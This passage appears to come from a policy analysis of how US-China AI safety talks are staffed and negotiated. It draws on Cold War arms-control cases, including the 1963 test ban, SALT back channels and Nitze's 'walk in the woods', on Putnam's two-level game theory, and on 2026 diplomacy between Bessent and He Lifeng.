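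AI negotiators would run the same risk if they asked experts to certify, for example, the amount of computation below which a model is safe, since that figure would also keep changing.

### Harriman in Moscow

By early 1963 the two governments were arguing mainly about how many inspections to allow each year. Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed the Americans had already indicated they would accept that number, apparently because of a private conversation between the US negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. The Americans later came down to seven, but seismology could not show that seven inspections were enough and three were too few.

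In July President John Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow. Harriman was an under secretary of state and a former businessman who had been ambassador there during the Second World War, and Khrushchev knew him. Britain sent its science minister, Lord Hailsham, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko negotiated for the Soviet Union. Harriman was to try for a complete test ban first, but Khrushchev again refused to admit inspectors. He had already said publicly that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests.

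Harriman accepted a more limited treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could detect them with its own instruments from outside the other's borders. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a frontier. A ban on underground tests would have required inspectors, so leaving it out meant the negotiators no longer had to resolve the arguments about control posts, earthquakes and cavities.

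The negotiators still had ten days of bargaining to do, and almost none of it was scientific. Gromyko wanted a non-aggression pact between the Western and Soviet alliances, but Harriman would promise only to discuss one with America's allies. The Americans insisted on a clause that let a country withdraw. They also did not want East Germany's signature to imply that they recognised it as a state. The negotiators therefore let countries sign in Washington, London or Moscow, so that each of the three governments could deal with the signatories it recognised.

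Negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July 1963, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. Harriman, the chief US negotiator, thought experts should point out the dangers in an agreement and political leaders should decide whether its advantages outweighed them. He could be relaxed about the technical side partly because scientists had spent five years working out what each country could detect, and he knew from their work which part of the ban to give up.

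The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new warheads. Both countries moved their testing underground, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

### Kissinger's back channel

Harriman was a presidential envoy, but he was also a senior State Department official conducting the only negotiation under way. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) show what can happen when an envoy negotiates behind a delegation already at work.

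The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led a delegation with broad expertise. It included Llewellyn Thompson, a career diplomat who had twice been ambassador in Moscow, the physicist Harold Brown, the former defence official Paul Nitze and a serving general. President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had a private channel to the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, and in January 1971 he began using it to negotiate on SALT without telling Smith.

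The delegations were deadlocked over what to limit first. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement on missile defences, while the Americans wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time because the Soviet force was still growing. In about four months, Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed that the two countries would concentrate on a treaty about defences and, together with it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Nixon announced this on 20 May 1971. Smith had learned of the secret talks only shortly before.

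The back channel was faster because Kissinger didn't have to clear each proposal with the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, and because Dobrynin knew that Kissinger spoke for Nixon. Few people knew about the talks, so opponents had no early drafts to attack.

But the formula did not say whether the offensive limits covered missiles on submarines, which Smith's delegation had been trying to include. When Dobrynin asked about this in the back channel, Kissinger told him that the United States could accept either answer. After the May announcement, Soviet negotiators maintained that submarine missiles were outside the deal. The delay favoured Moscow because the Soviet Union was building missile submarines rapidly and the United States was building none.

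Settling the matter took nearly a year. In April 1972 Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow, where the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to include the submarines in return for high Soviet limits. The Soviet Union could have up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 missiles, while the American limits were 44 and 710. The final text counted about 740 Soviet submarine missiles as deployed or under construction, so Moscow could add 210 more if it retired older weapons in exchange. Smith complained that the Soviet limits were close to what American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build anyway.

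Kissinger could reasonably argue that any negotiator would have had little to bargain with, because the United States had no submarines under construction that it could offer to cancel, and that a high ceiling was better than none. Nobody can know whether Smith would have got lower numbers. The back channel is much easier to blame for the ambiguity of the 1971 formula, because the people who knew why submarine missiles mattered had no chance to read it before Nixon announced it. Soviet leaders could also compare what Kissinger and Smith were telling them, while Smith did not know about Kissinger's talks.

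The secrecy continued through the Moscow summit in May 1972, where Kissinger and Soviet leaders settled the last disputes while Smith's delegation waited in Helsinki to turn the results into treaty language. The Senate approved the treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2. Congress also accepted the offensive limits but, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union.

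### The Geneva AI talks of May 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following the agreement between Biden and Xi the previous November. The talks involved neither a secret envoy nor a delegation with a text to negotiate. In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), Manoj Harjani describes the participants as mid-level officials and says both governments expected no tangible outcome.

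Two officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff; and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led for Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither government put its arms-control officials in charge. China's choice of the department that handled relations with the United States suggests it saw AI as part of the wider relationship.

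Accounts of the rest of the teams conflict. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Asia Society says the Geneva talks sorely lacked technical expertise and blames the use of generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council. China's official account listed participants from its science, planning, cyberspace and industry agencies as well as the foreign ministry, and said the US Commerce Department also took part. So people from agencies that dealt with the technology attended, but attendance lists don't show how much they knew about advanced models or whether they spoke.

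The two governments issued separate accounts of the meeting and no joint text. According to Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, the National Security Council said its envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and that the two sides had exchanged views on safety and risk management. It called the discussions "candid and constructive". Beijing said that its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology worldwide.

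The Chinese complaint was mostly about export controls, which American officials had said beforehand were not up for negotiation. The Americans therefore had no authority to discuss China's main demand, and a discussion of extreme risks offered Beijing little that it had asked for. A few more computer scientists would have improved the conversation about risk, but they could not have changed either government's instructions.

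That makes Asia Society's explanation less convincing. It says the Geneva channel ended with the change of US administration primarily because it was staffed by generalists rather than by institutions with technical ability and authority over advanced models. Better staffing might have helped, but a new president who disliked his predecessor's policies could have closed a channel staffed by engineers just as easily. Harjani warned at the time that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

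Diplomacy around the meeting did have one result. Earlier that May, according to RSIS, a State Department official had publicly urged China to match the American commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Officials had identified a position that both governments could state publicly, but it took Biden and Xi to make a joint statement on it six months later.

### The case for engineers

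The most direct criticism of leaving AI talks to diplomats comes from *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, a week before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. It says that Beijing sent non-technical foreign ministry representatives to the Biden-era talks, and that "substituting diplomats for engineers and scientists" greatly limited their substance. It argues that the Trump administration was repeating the mistake by putting Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge, because the Treasury may be the right department for tariffs and currencies but should not set technical norms for AI safety.

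R Street Institute's deeper worry is that finance officials, who are used to producing something for leaders to announce, might agree to binding commitments or numerical measures because these look like achievements at a summit. The officials might not understand that nobody can check them. It gives the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while countries that kept their word gave up theirs.

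The convention shows the risk of leaving out verification, but it is poor evidence against using diplomats, because it had no inspection system for anyone to misjudge. Fujimoto and Benz list the obstacles that have since kept governments from adding one: many governments and private companies have a stake in biology, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. A biologist on the delegation could have explained all this, but the explanation would not have made Moscow honest, as the Soviet programme itself employed thousands of scientists.

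The article also recommends that the two governments set up crisis channels and move towards a consensus on military systems that use AI, and it praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. These projects are as much political as technical. Engineers can secure a line, but governments decide who may use it and what the other side may infer from a call. Because the R Street Institute opposes any enforceable limit on American AI, its ideal delegation would also have fewer concessions to offer.

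Engineers are most useful when the subject is testing. Singer wants the two countries to start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, such as how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He would not let them explain how they try to extract sensitive data from a model, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. A diplomat could state that rule but might not notice when answering a follow-up question would break it. Singer therefore wants the government to work closely with the companies that build the models, while keeping their commercial interests in mind.

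Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model. Asia Society observes that in Washington this can sound like a request for American technology. If a Chinese delegate asked for such access, an American engineer could explain what it would reveal and perhaps suggest a safer test. But the engineer would have no authority to grant access, to ask for inspections of a Chinese laboratory in return, or to judge whether Congress would tolerate the exchange.

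The same is true of the "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Singer thinks the United States should reject it. An expert can estimate how much the chips would help Chinese developers, but only the president and the agencies that run the controls can accept or refuse the trade. In 1958 the scientists could likewise recommend inspections but not promise that either country would admit the inspectors.

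Neither profession can therefore do the whole job. A sensible arrangement would put a political official or diplomat in charge and let engineers stop any proposal that doesn't make technical sense. The engineers would also need to know something about negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz advise AI researchers to learn how arms-control specialists think about agreements, verification and deterrence before they try to help.

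### Treasury and the trade negotiators

The US-China AI dialogue of 2026 grew out of trade negotiations. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had confirmed the two governments would hold formal talks on AI. Washington had not issued a similar statement when Asia Society wrote about the plan. In July, the Washington Examiner cited a Reuters report that the first round would take place shortly before Xi's visit to the United States (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

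On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese delegation led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily mentioned AI last in its account of the meeting.

Bessent has the job because he has been interested in AI for some time and Trump gave him authority over the trade talks. He has the access to the president that Smith lacked in 1971. However, the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the other agencies that want to take part in the talks.

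He Lifeng is also a strong choice for trade and a less obvious one for AI. He oversees finance and the US trade negotiations, and has influence in the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. But another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, supervises science and technology. Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, has a role in the party commission that oversees the internet regulator, which examines AI services before they reach the public. He Lifeng can bargain over chips and tariffs, but he would need the cooperation of other powerful officials to change how China tests or controls its models.

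Choosing trade negotiators makes it easier to link AI safety to tariffs, since the same people can discuss both. But a quarrel over chips or soya beans can then hold up a safety agreement that both countries want.

For a time it seemed that Bessent might also take over domestic AI policy. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’*, named him a frontrunner in September, citing three unnamed sources. On 4 October, Trump instead chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former financial regulator. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel director and the defence department's research chief among the other members of the "Super Intelligence Force" that Clayton will lead. It lists no members from the State Department or the Treasury.

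Trump said the group would coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others at home. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. Bessent therefore went to Shenzhen in November before his government had finished deciding what it was responsible for. Clayton had already rejected a pause in AI development because he said other countries would carry on, so Bessent would have had little room to discuss one.

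### Agencies that compete for authority

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals. The people who know how to test advanced models generally lack the power to make decisions, while the decision-makers often cannot judge the tests. The table lists the main bodies Asia Society discusses.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; Energy Department for nuclear risks | No single government tester; several institutes, including Shanghai AI Laboratory |
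| Security and intelligence | National Security Agency; Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; armed forces |
| Industry and trade controls | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; industry and commerce ministries |
| Conducting talks | Treasury; State Department | He Lifeng's trade team; foreign ministry |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. Its agreements with AI companies are voluntary, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government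 implemented a new executive order.

That order set up a classified process for judging whether a model has dangerous hacking abilities. It invites companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but they can decline. The National Cyber Director's office helped draft the order and has been trying to become the lead agency on advanced models. Asia Society thinks the office is a poor fit because the subject extends well beyond cybersecurity. It also expects the National Security Agency to demand a major role. The NSA has the expertise, but China would probably be wary of discussing safety with an organisation that spies on it.

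The Energy Department may be easier to use. Since April 2024 its nuclear specialists have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Neither government wants such knowledge to spread to other countries or to terrorists, so Asia Society suggests that technical exchanges might begin there.

China has no close equivalent of the American testing center. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is under US trade restrictions, which would make meetings awkward. The foreign ministry relies heavily on outside scholars and cannot give orders to the security services, the armed forces or the planning commission. An American who reached an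 understanding with a Chinese diplomat therefore could not be sure that anyone with power over AI had agreed to it.

Beijing has similar reasons to doubt American promises. In mid-November Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quotes him as saying "Commerce has the pen". He said State, Defense and the trade representative had agreed with the Treasury for months. Their agreement had made no difference because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department controlled the decision.

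The White House then ordered Commerce to impose the November curbs on remote chip use, but within hours Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" of the argument and would make a decision. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) concludes that he had left the struggle between Bessent and Lutnick unresolved.

Rivals can exploit divisions within a government. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. A Chinese negotiator who dislikes the Treasury's answer on chips has a reason to ask the Commerce Department or the president instead.

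Other officials depend on Bessent, as they did on Kissinger, to learn what the leaders agreed. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both his account of the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions and the Chinese state news agency's report of a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The two statements are compatible, but a Chinese official could accept Xi's remark without accepting a specific rule for the armed forces.

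### The State Department after 2025

The State Department had been building a specialist staff before Trump returned to office. It opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in 2022 and an office for the special envoy for critical and emerging technology in early 2023. Center took part in the Geneva talks as acting head of that office. The envoy's position ended with the change of administration.

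In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation of the whole State Department. The official plan reduced the number of offices in Washington from 734 to 602 and moved the cyber bureau under the department's senior economic official. It also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats on the security side, to deal with dangers from cyberspace, outer space and technologies such as AI, and merged the bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation. In July the department told 1,107 civil servants and 246 members of the foreign service in the United States, 1,353 employees in all, that they would lose their jobs.

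These totals cover every subject the department deals with, so they do not show how many AI specialists it lost. But about four fifths of those dismissed were civil servants, who often stay with a technical subject for many years while foreign service officers move between countries. The reorganisation may therefore have damaged the department's expertise more than the number of diplomats dismissed would suggest.

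Responsibility for AI is also divided within the department. Asia Society considers the arms-control staff the natural choice for talks about nuclear stability and the risk of escalation. It doubts that the same approach would suit the testing and release of commercial models, where companies have a lot of money at stake. On the economic side, Under Secretary Jacob Helberg runs Pax Silica, an initiative to protect the supply chain for American data centres. He could plausibly join the dialogue with China, although he does not seem to have worked much on how to govern advanced models.

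The department could train more of its people. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025) recommends regular AI training for every officer and promotion based partly on AI literacy. Much of that proposal is about using AI for diplomatic work, such as analysing debates or simulating negotiations. An officer who is good at this may still know little about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so the department would also need some specialists.

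Secretary of State Rubio joined Trump and Bessent at the November talks in Shenzhen, so the State Department was represented. Bessent has access to Trump, and a permanent staff could add continuity. His influence depends on Trump, who has two years left in office, and an agreement with China would have to last longer than that. Unless career officials attend the meetings and keep the records, the next administration may have to rely on Chinese officials' accounts to reconstruct what its predecessor promised.

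## Finding terms that rival governments can accept

Even a well-staffed delegation has to find terms that the other government prefers to walking away. Each government compares an offer with what it expects to happen without a deal. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party expects to be better than no deal. These expectations can be wrong, so a government may refuse terms it later wishes it had accepted.

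When negotiators can't find such a deal on one subject, they can try linkage, which means bringing in another. They may offer something, such as chips in return for safety rules, or make a threat. In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law. Secretary of State Alexander Haig then told Paul Nitze, his negotiator on missiles in Europe, to warn the Soviets privately that their conduct towards Poland could affect the talks, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of a Nitze biography.

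### Approval at home

Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared a leader in international talks to someone playing a game at two tables. The leader faces foreign counterparts at one table, and at the other faces legislators, ministries, companies and anyone else at home who could stop the leader from carrying out a deal. Putnam called the set of deals that would win approval at home a "win-set". Both governments must get the same text approved, so a deal has to fall within both win-sets.

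Putnam used "ratification" to mean any decision at home that a deal needs to take effect, whether or not anyone votes. Authoritarian governments therefore have win-sets too. One of his examples is Japan in 1930, where the armed forces had a special role in approving the London naval treaty. In China today, the security services could probably ruin an agreement on reporting AI incidents just by withholding the reports.

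A leader who signs a deal outside the home win-set, the range of agreements that would win approval at home, will break it without meaning to. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule that raised the duty on certain imports, but Congress refused to approve the change. Better inspection does not prevent this kind of failure, because the negotiator intended to comply.

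Opposition at home can also strengthen a negotiator. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that a treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators, which made American refusals easier to believe. But too much opposition can leave the two sides' win-sets with no overlap. Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements on the Falkland Islands, but each was rejected in London or Buenos Aires, and in 1982 the two countries went to war.

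Sometimes a foreign demand helps one side of an argument at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, the United States to free its domestic oil prices, and Japan to aim for faster growth. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were asking for but could not get it adopted alone. The three governments kept nearly all their promises.

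He even thought a divided government might reach agreement more easily than a united one. Suppose 45 per cent of legislators would accept only deal A, 45 per cent only deal B, and 10 per cent either. Each deal would pass with 55 per cent, so the negotiator has two to offer. If 90 per cent would accept only A, the negotiator can offer only A.

Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archives on the Vietnam talks to challenge the theory. Another limitation is that the basic model assumes negotiators have no aims beyond a deal their side will approve, although Putnam drops that assumption later in his article.

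### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. They measure how much better or worse off each party would be with a deal than without one, so no deal counts as zero.

Washington proposes that each government notify the other of serious AI incidents. The White House scores this at +3. China scores it at −1, because it would welcome the warnings but expects to lose more by describing its own failures to a rival. China therefore asks for broad relief from chip controls as well. China scores that relief at +9 and the White House scores it at −8, so the package comes to −5 for the White House, which refuses.

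The negotiators then try a smaller concession, in which Washington would promise to add no new chip restrictions for 12 months. The White House would lose 2 points and China would gain 3. Both would now be better off than with no deal.

But Congress can write chip restrictions into law. Suppose it values notification at only 1 point and dislikes the freeze as much as the White House does. The package is then worth −1 to Congress. If Congress has the votes to override the president, it can remove the deal from the bargaining range, even though both negotiators still want it.

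| Package (invented scores) | White House | Congress | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notification alone | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Notification and broad chip relief | −5 | −7 | +8 |
| Notification and a 12-month freeze | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Notification, freeze and Chinese farm purchases | +2 | +1 | +1 |

One remedy is to shorten the freeze. With these values, each month takes a sixth of a point each from the White House and Congress and gives China a quarter of a point. China needs more than four months to come out ahead. The White House would accept any freeze under 18 months, but Congress would accept only one under six. All three would therefore accept a five-month freeze, which would also suit Washington better than the original package did. If Congress would tolerate no more than three months, no length would satisfy both Congress and China.

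The last row of the table shows another remedy, in which China promises to buy more American crops. This lowers the deal's value to China by 1 point but raises it by 2 for Congress and 1 for the White House. Putnam called this synergistic linkage. Legislators dislike the freeze just as much, but the deal gives them something they could not get by passing a law, because Congress cannot order China to buy soya beans.

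Real negotiators do not have a table like this. Each government hides its scores from the other, and its own officials disagree about them and may not know what they would accept until they see a specific proposal.

### The walk in the woods

In the summer of 1982 two negotiators worked out such a proposal without waiting for their governments to ask for one. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach the capitals of Western Europe. In 1979 the NATO countries had decided to put new American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer talks on limiting them. They planned to deploy 572 missiles with one warhead each, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles (Congressional Research Service, 1983). The Pershings could in theory hit the western Soviet Union less than eight minutes after launch, according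 to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*. The cruise missiles would take hours because they flew at about the speed of an airliner.

President Ronald Reagan opened with the "zero option", an offer to cancel all the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger had recommended the offer while predicting that Moscow would certainly reject it. The Soviet Union wanted no new American missiles in Europe and insisted on counting British and French nuclear forces in the American total.

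Nitze, who had served on the SALT delegation a decade earlier, thought the zero option was a good opening position but not a likely result. He also feared that public protest would make European governments refuse the missiles, and that he would then have nothing left to trade. In July he met his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, outside Geneva. They walked in the woods, sat down on a pile of felled trees and went through some papers Nitze had brought, which ended with a compromise in 15 parts. The main terms were these:

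- Each country could have 75 launchers in Europe. A Soviet launcher carried one SS-20 with three warheads, and an American launcher carried four cruise missiles, so the limits came to 225 Soviet warheads and 300 American ones.
- The United States would not deploy the Pershing II.
- The Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90.
- Each country could keep 150 medium-range nuclear aircraft in Europe.

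Both sides would have given up a good deal. That November, CIA director William Casey estimated that the Soviet Union had 200 SS-20s west of the Urals. By that estimate, it would have had to remove more than 60 per cent of them. It would also have dropped its demand about British and French forces. The United States would have lost its fastest new missile and about a third of the planned cruise missiles.

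Nitze had not cleared the papers with the White House or the State Department. He believed he had permission to explore any significant movement, but Richard Boverie, the arms-control director on the National Security Council staff, wrote that he had "gone far beyond his instructions". Boverie thought the ideas could lead to an early agreement, but worried that Moscow would stop taking the zero option seriously now that Reagan's negotiator had discussed an alternative.

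Pentagon opposition defeated the proposal in Washington. According to Time, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence and once Nitze's protégé, persuaded Weinberger to fight it, and Reagan decided not to give up the Pershings. Moscow also refused, probably because it thought it could avoid facing any American missiles by holding out. Edward Rowny, who led the parallel US talks on long-range weapons, recalled in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviet refusal came first.

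In Putnam's terms, Nitze's package was outside the American win-set as long as Reagan listened to Weinberger. The Soviet refusal depended on a forecast that proved wrong when the West German parliament approved the Pershings on 22 November 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Once the missiles were in place, the Soviets had to live with them unless they reached a deal.

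Formal talks resumed in March 1985. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whereas Nitze and Kvitsinsky had proposed a ceiling. *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from ADST's oral-history archive of American diplomats, gives the totals as 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union could have kept 165 SS-20s under the 1982 terms, but it destroyed the last of its 654 in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019).

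Rowny argued that giving up the Pershings in 1982 would have made a satisfactory treaty impossible. The result supports him, but ADST also credits NATO's unity and the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Nobody could have counted on his rise in 1982, so an official at the time could reasonably have preferred 75 launchers to a gamble on zero.

Nitze kept his job, and in March 1983 Reagan himself offered an interim deal short of zero. But that autumn Nitze learned how easily the other side could misuse an informal conversation. After he spoke privately with Kvitsinsky again, Soviet ambassadors told European governments that Nitze had proposed cancelling the entire NATO deployment if Moscow cut its SS-20s in Europe to 120. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* describes this as an attempt, shortly before the West German vote, to make the conversation look like a repeat of the walk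 in the woods.

### Trying out terms through Track Two

The Soviet claim was damaging because Nitze represented the US government. A retired official or a professor at a Track Two meeting can suggest the same exchange without anyone mistaking it for an American offer. If the response is promising, participants can tell serving officials, who may then raise the exchange through formal channels.

The usual Cold War example is missile defence. In the early 1960s many people, including Soviet leaders, thought that a weapon that only shot down incoming missiles could not threaten anyone. The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann challenged this view in 1964 in Udaipur, India, at one of the Pugwash conferences, which had brought Western and communist scientists together since 1957. They argued that if one country built a defence, its rival would build more missiles to get through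 it, and both would end up with larger arsenals.

The Soviet government took years to accept the idea. When US Defence Secretary Robert McNamara put the case to Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was immoral. Yet by 1970 Soviet negotiators were asking for a treaty on missile defences, and the 1972 treaty limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

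The scientists probably helped, since some of the Soviet participants had influence at home and heard the argument well before American officials made it to Kosygin. But Moscow had other reasons to change its mind. Its own defensive system was expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, and Soviet leaders wanted to limit the American system that the US Senate narrowly backed in 1969. The order of events therefore doesn't show how much influence the scientists had.

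Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese on military AI began in October 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of the Brookings Institution, led the first three rounds. They discussed which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons, how international law applied, and how people should oversee the systems, according to Zheng, in *China-US relations*.

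The most specific account of Track Two affecting policy comes from Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council staff. China cut off military talks in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Beran told NPR, in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, that the Americans used unofficial meetings to float ideas about what level the talks might resume at and what they might cover. Officials then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in 2023.

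Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told NPR that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in Track Two discussions. The discussions may well have made the wording familiar. But the United States had already adopted the policy in 2022 and publicly asked China to do the same, so Beijing could have learned about it without them.

Participants have given fewer details of the talks since then. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, took part in several in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and found them substantive, partly because nobody had to reach a public consensus. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said such meetings help each country learn the other's red lines and how it makes decisions. In the invented example, an American professor could ask whether Beijing would be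 interested in five months without new chip restrictions, and the question would not count as an offer from Washington.

A Chinese professor's answer might be of little use, though, because participants in Track Two talks cannot commit their governments and may not know what the security services or the armed forces would accept. They also need officials who will listen, and some participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged than its predecessors. Kennedy said Track Two could gain time and lay groundwork but could not make up for a lack of leadership.

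Many Chinese participants work for state universities or institutes, and some of those institutes have close ties to the government. For example, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, has held unofficial talks on cybersecurity with American experts. A delegate from such an institute can carry a message to people with power, but may also present the official position as a personal opinion, or have come mainly to find out what the Americans know. One delegation at a Track Two meeting may therefore be closer to its government than the other.

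The evidence that Track Two meetings succeed comes almost entirely from people who attended, and most of them have reason to think their time was well spent. The meetings are private, so outsiders usually cannot compare what people said there with what governments did next. A participant's dated paper would be much better evidence than a recollection if it proposed a phrase that neither government had used before and that later appeared in an official text. Without such records, the main argument for Track Two is that it costs little and carries little risk.

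### Chips in return for safety

Many Chinese commentators suspect that American proposals for restraint are a way of keeping China behind. Asia Times (2026) quotes Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, who predicted that the September summit would produce "toothless risk management clauses" and no American concession on chips. He thought Washington wanted global AI rules that would keep other countries permanently weaker. When American technology executives called for slower AI development that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

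The suspicion has some logic, because if both countries stop at their current level, the one ahead keeps its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave it some support in May. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports an interview in which he said the United States could have wholesome discussions about AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted the talks would be happening if China were that far ahead.

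Trump has a similar suspicion of China. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more, but Chinese models trail by an average of seven months in the Epoch index. If Trump is overestimating the lead, he is probably also overestimating how well the United States would do without an agreement, as Soviet leaders did in 1982.

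China had asked for relief from export controls at the 2024 Geneva talks, but the subject hardly came up in September 2026. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said it was not on the agenda for the AI discussion in New York, and that the trade talks had also excluded controls the United States regarded as national security matters. China's list of eight results from the summit did not mention export controls either, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

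Analysts offered two explanations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Beijing had become more confident that it could make its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2026, while the share held by Nvidia, AMD and other foreign firms fell from 34 per cent to 21 per cent. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, pointed to pressure in both countries not to compromise. He thought neither government would admit to progress on chips because opponents at home would call it a concession.

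The market figures make China look more independent than it is, because Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

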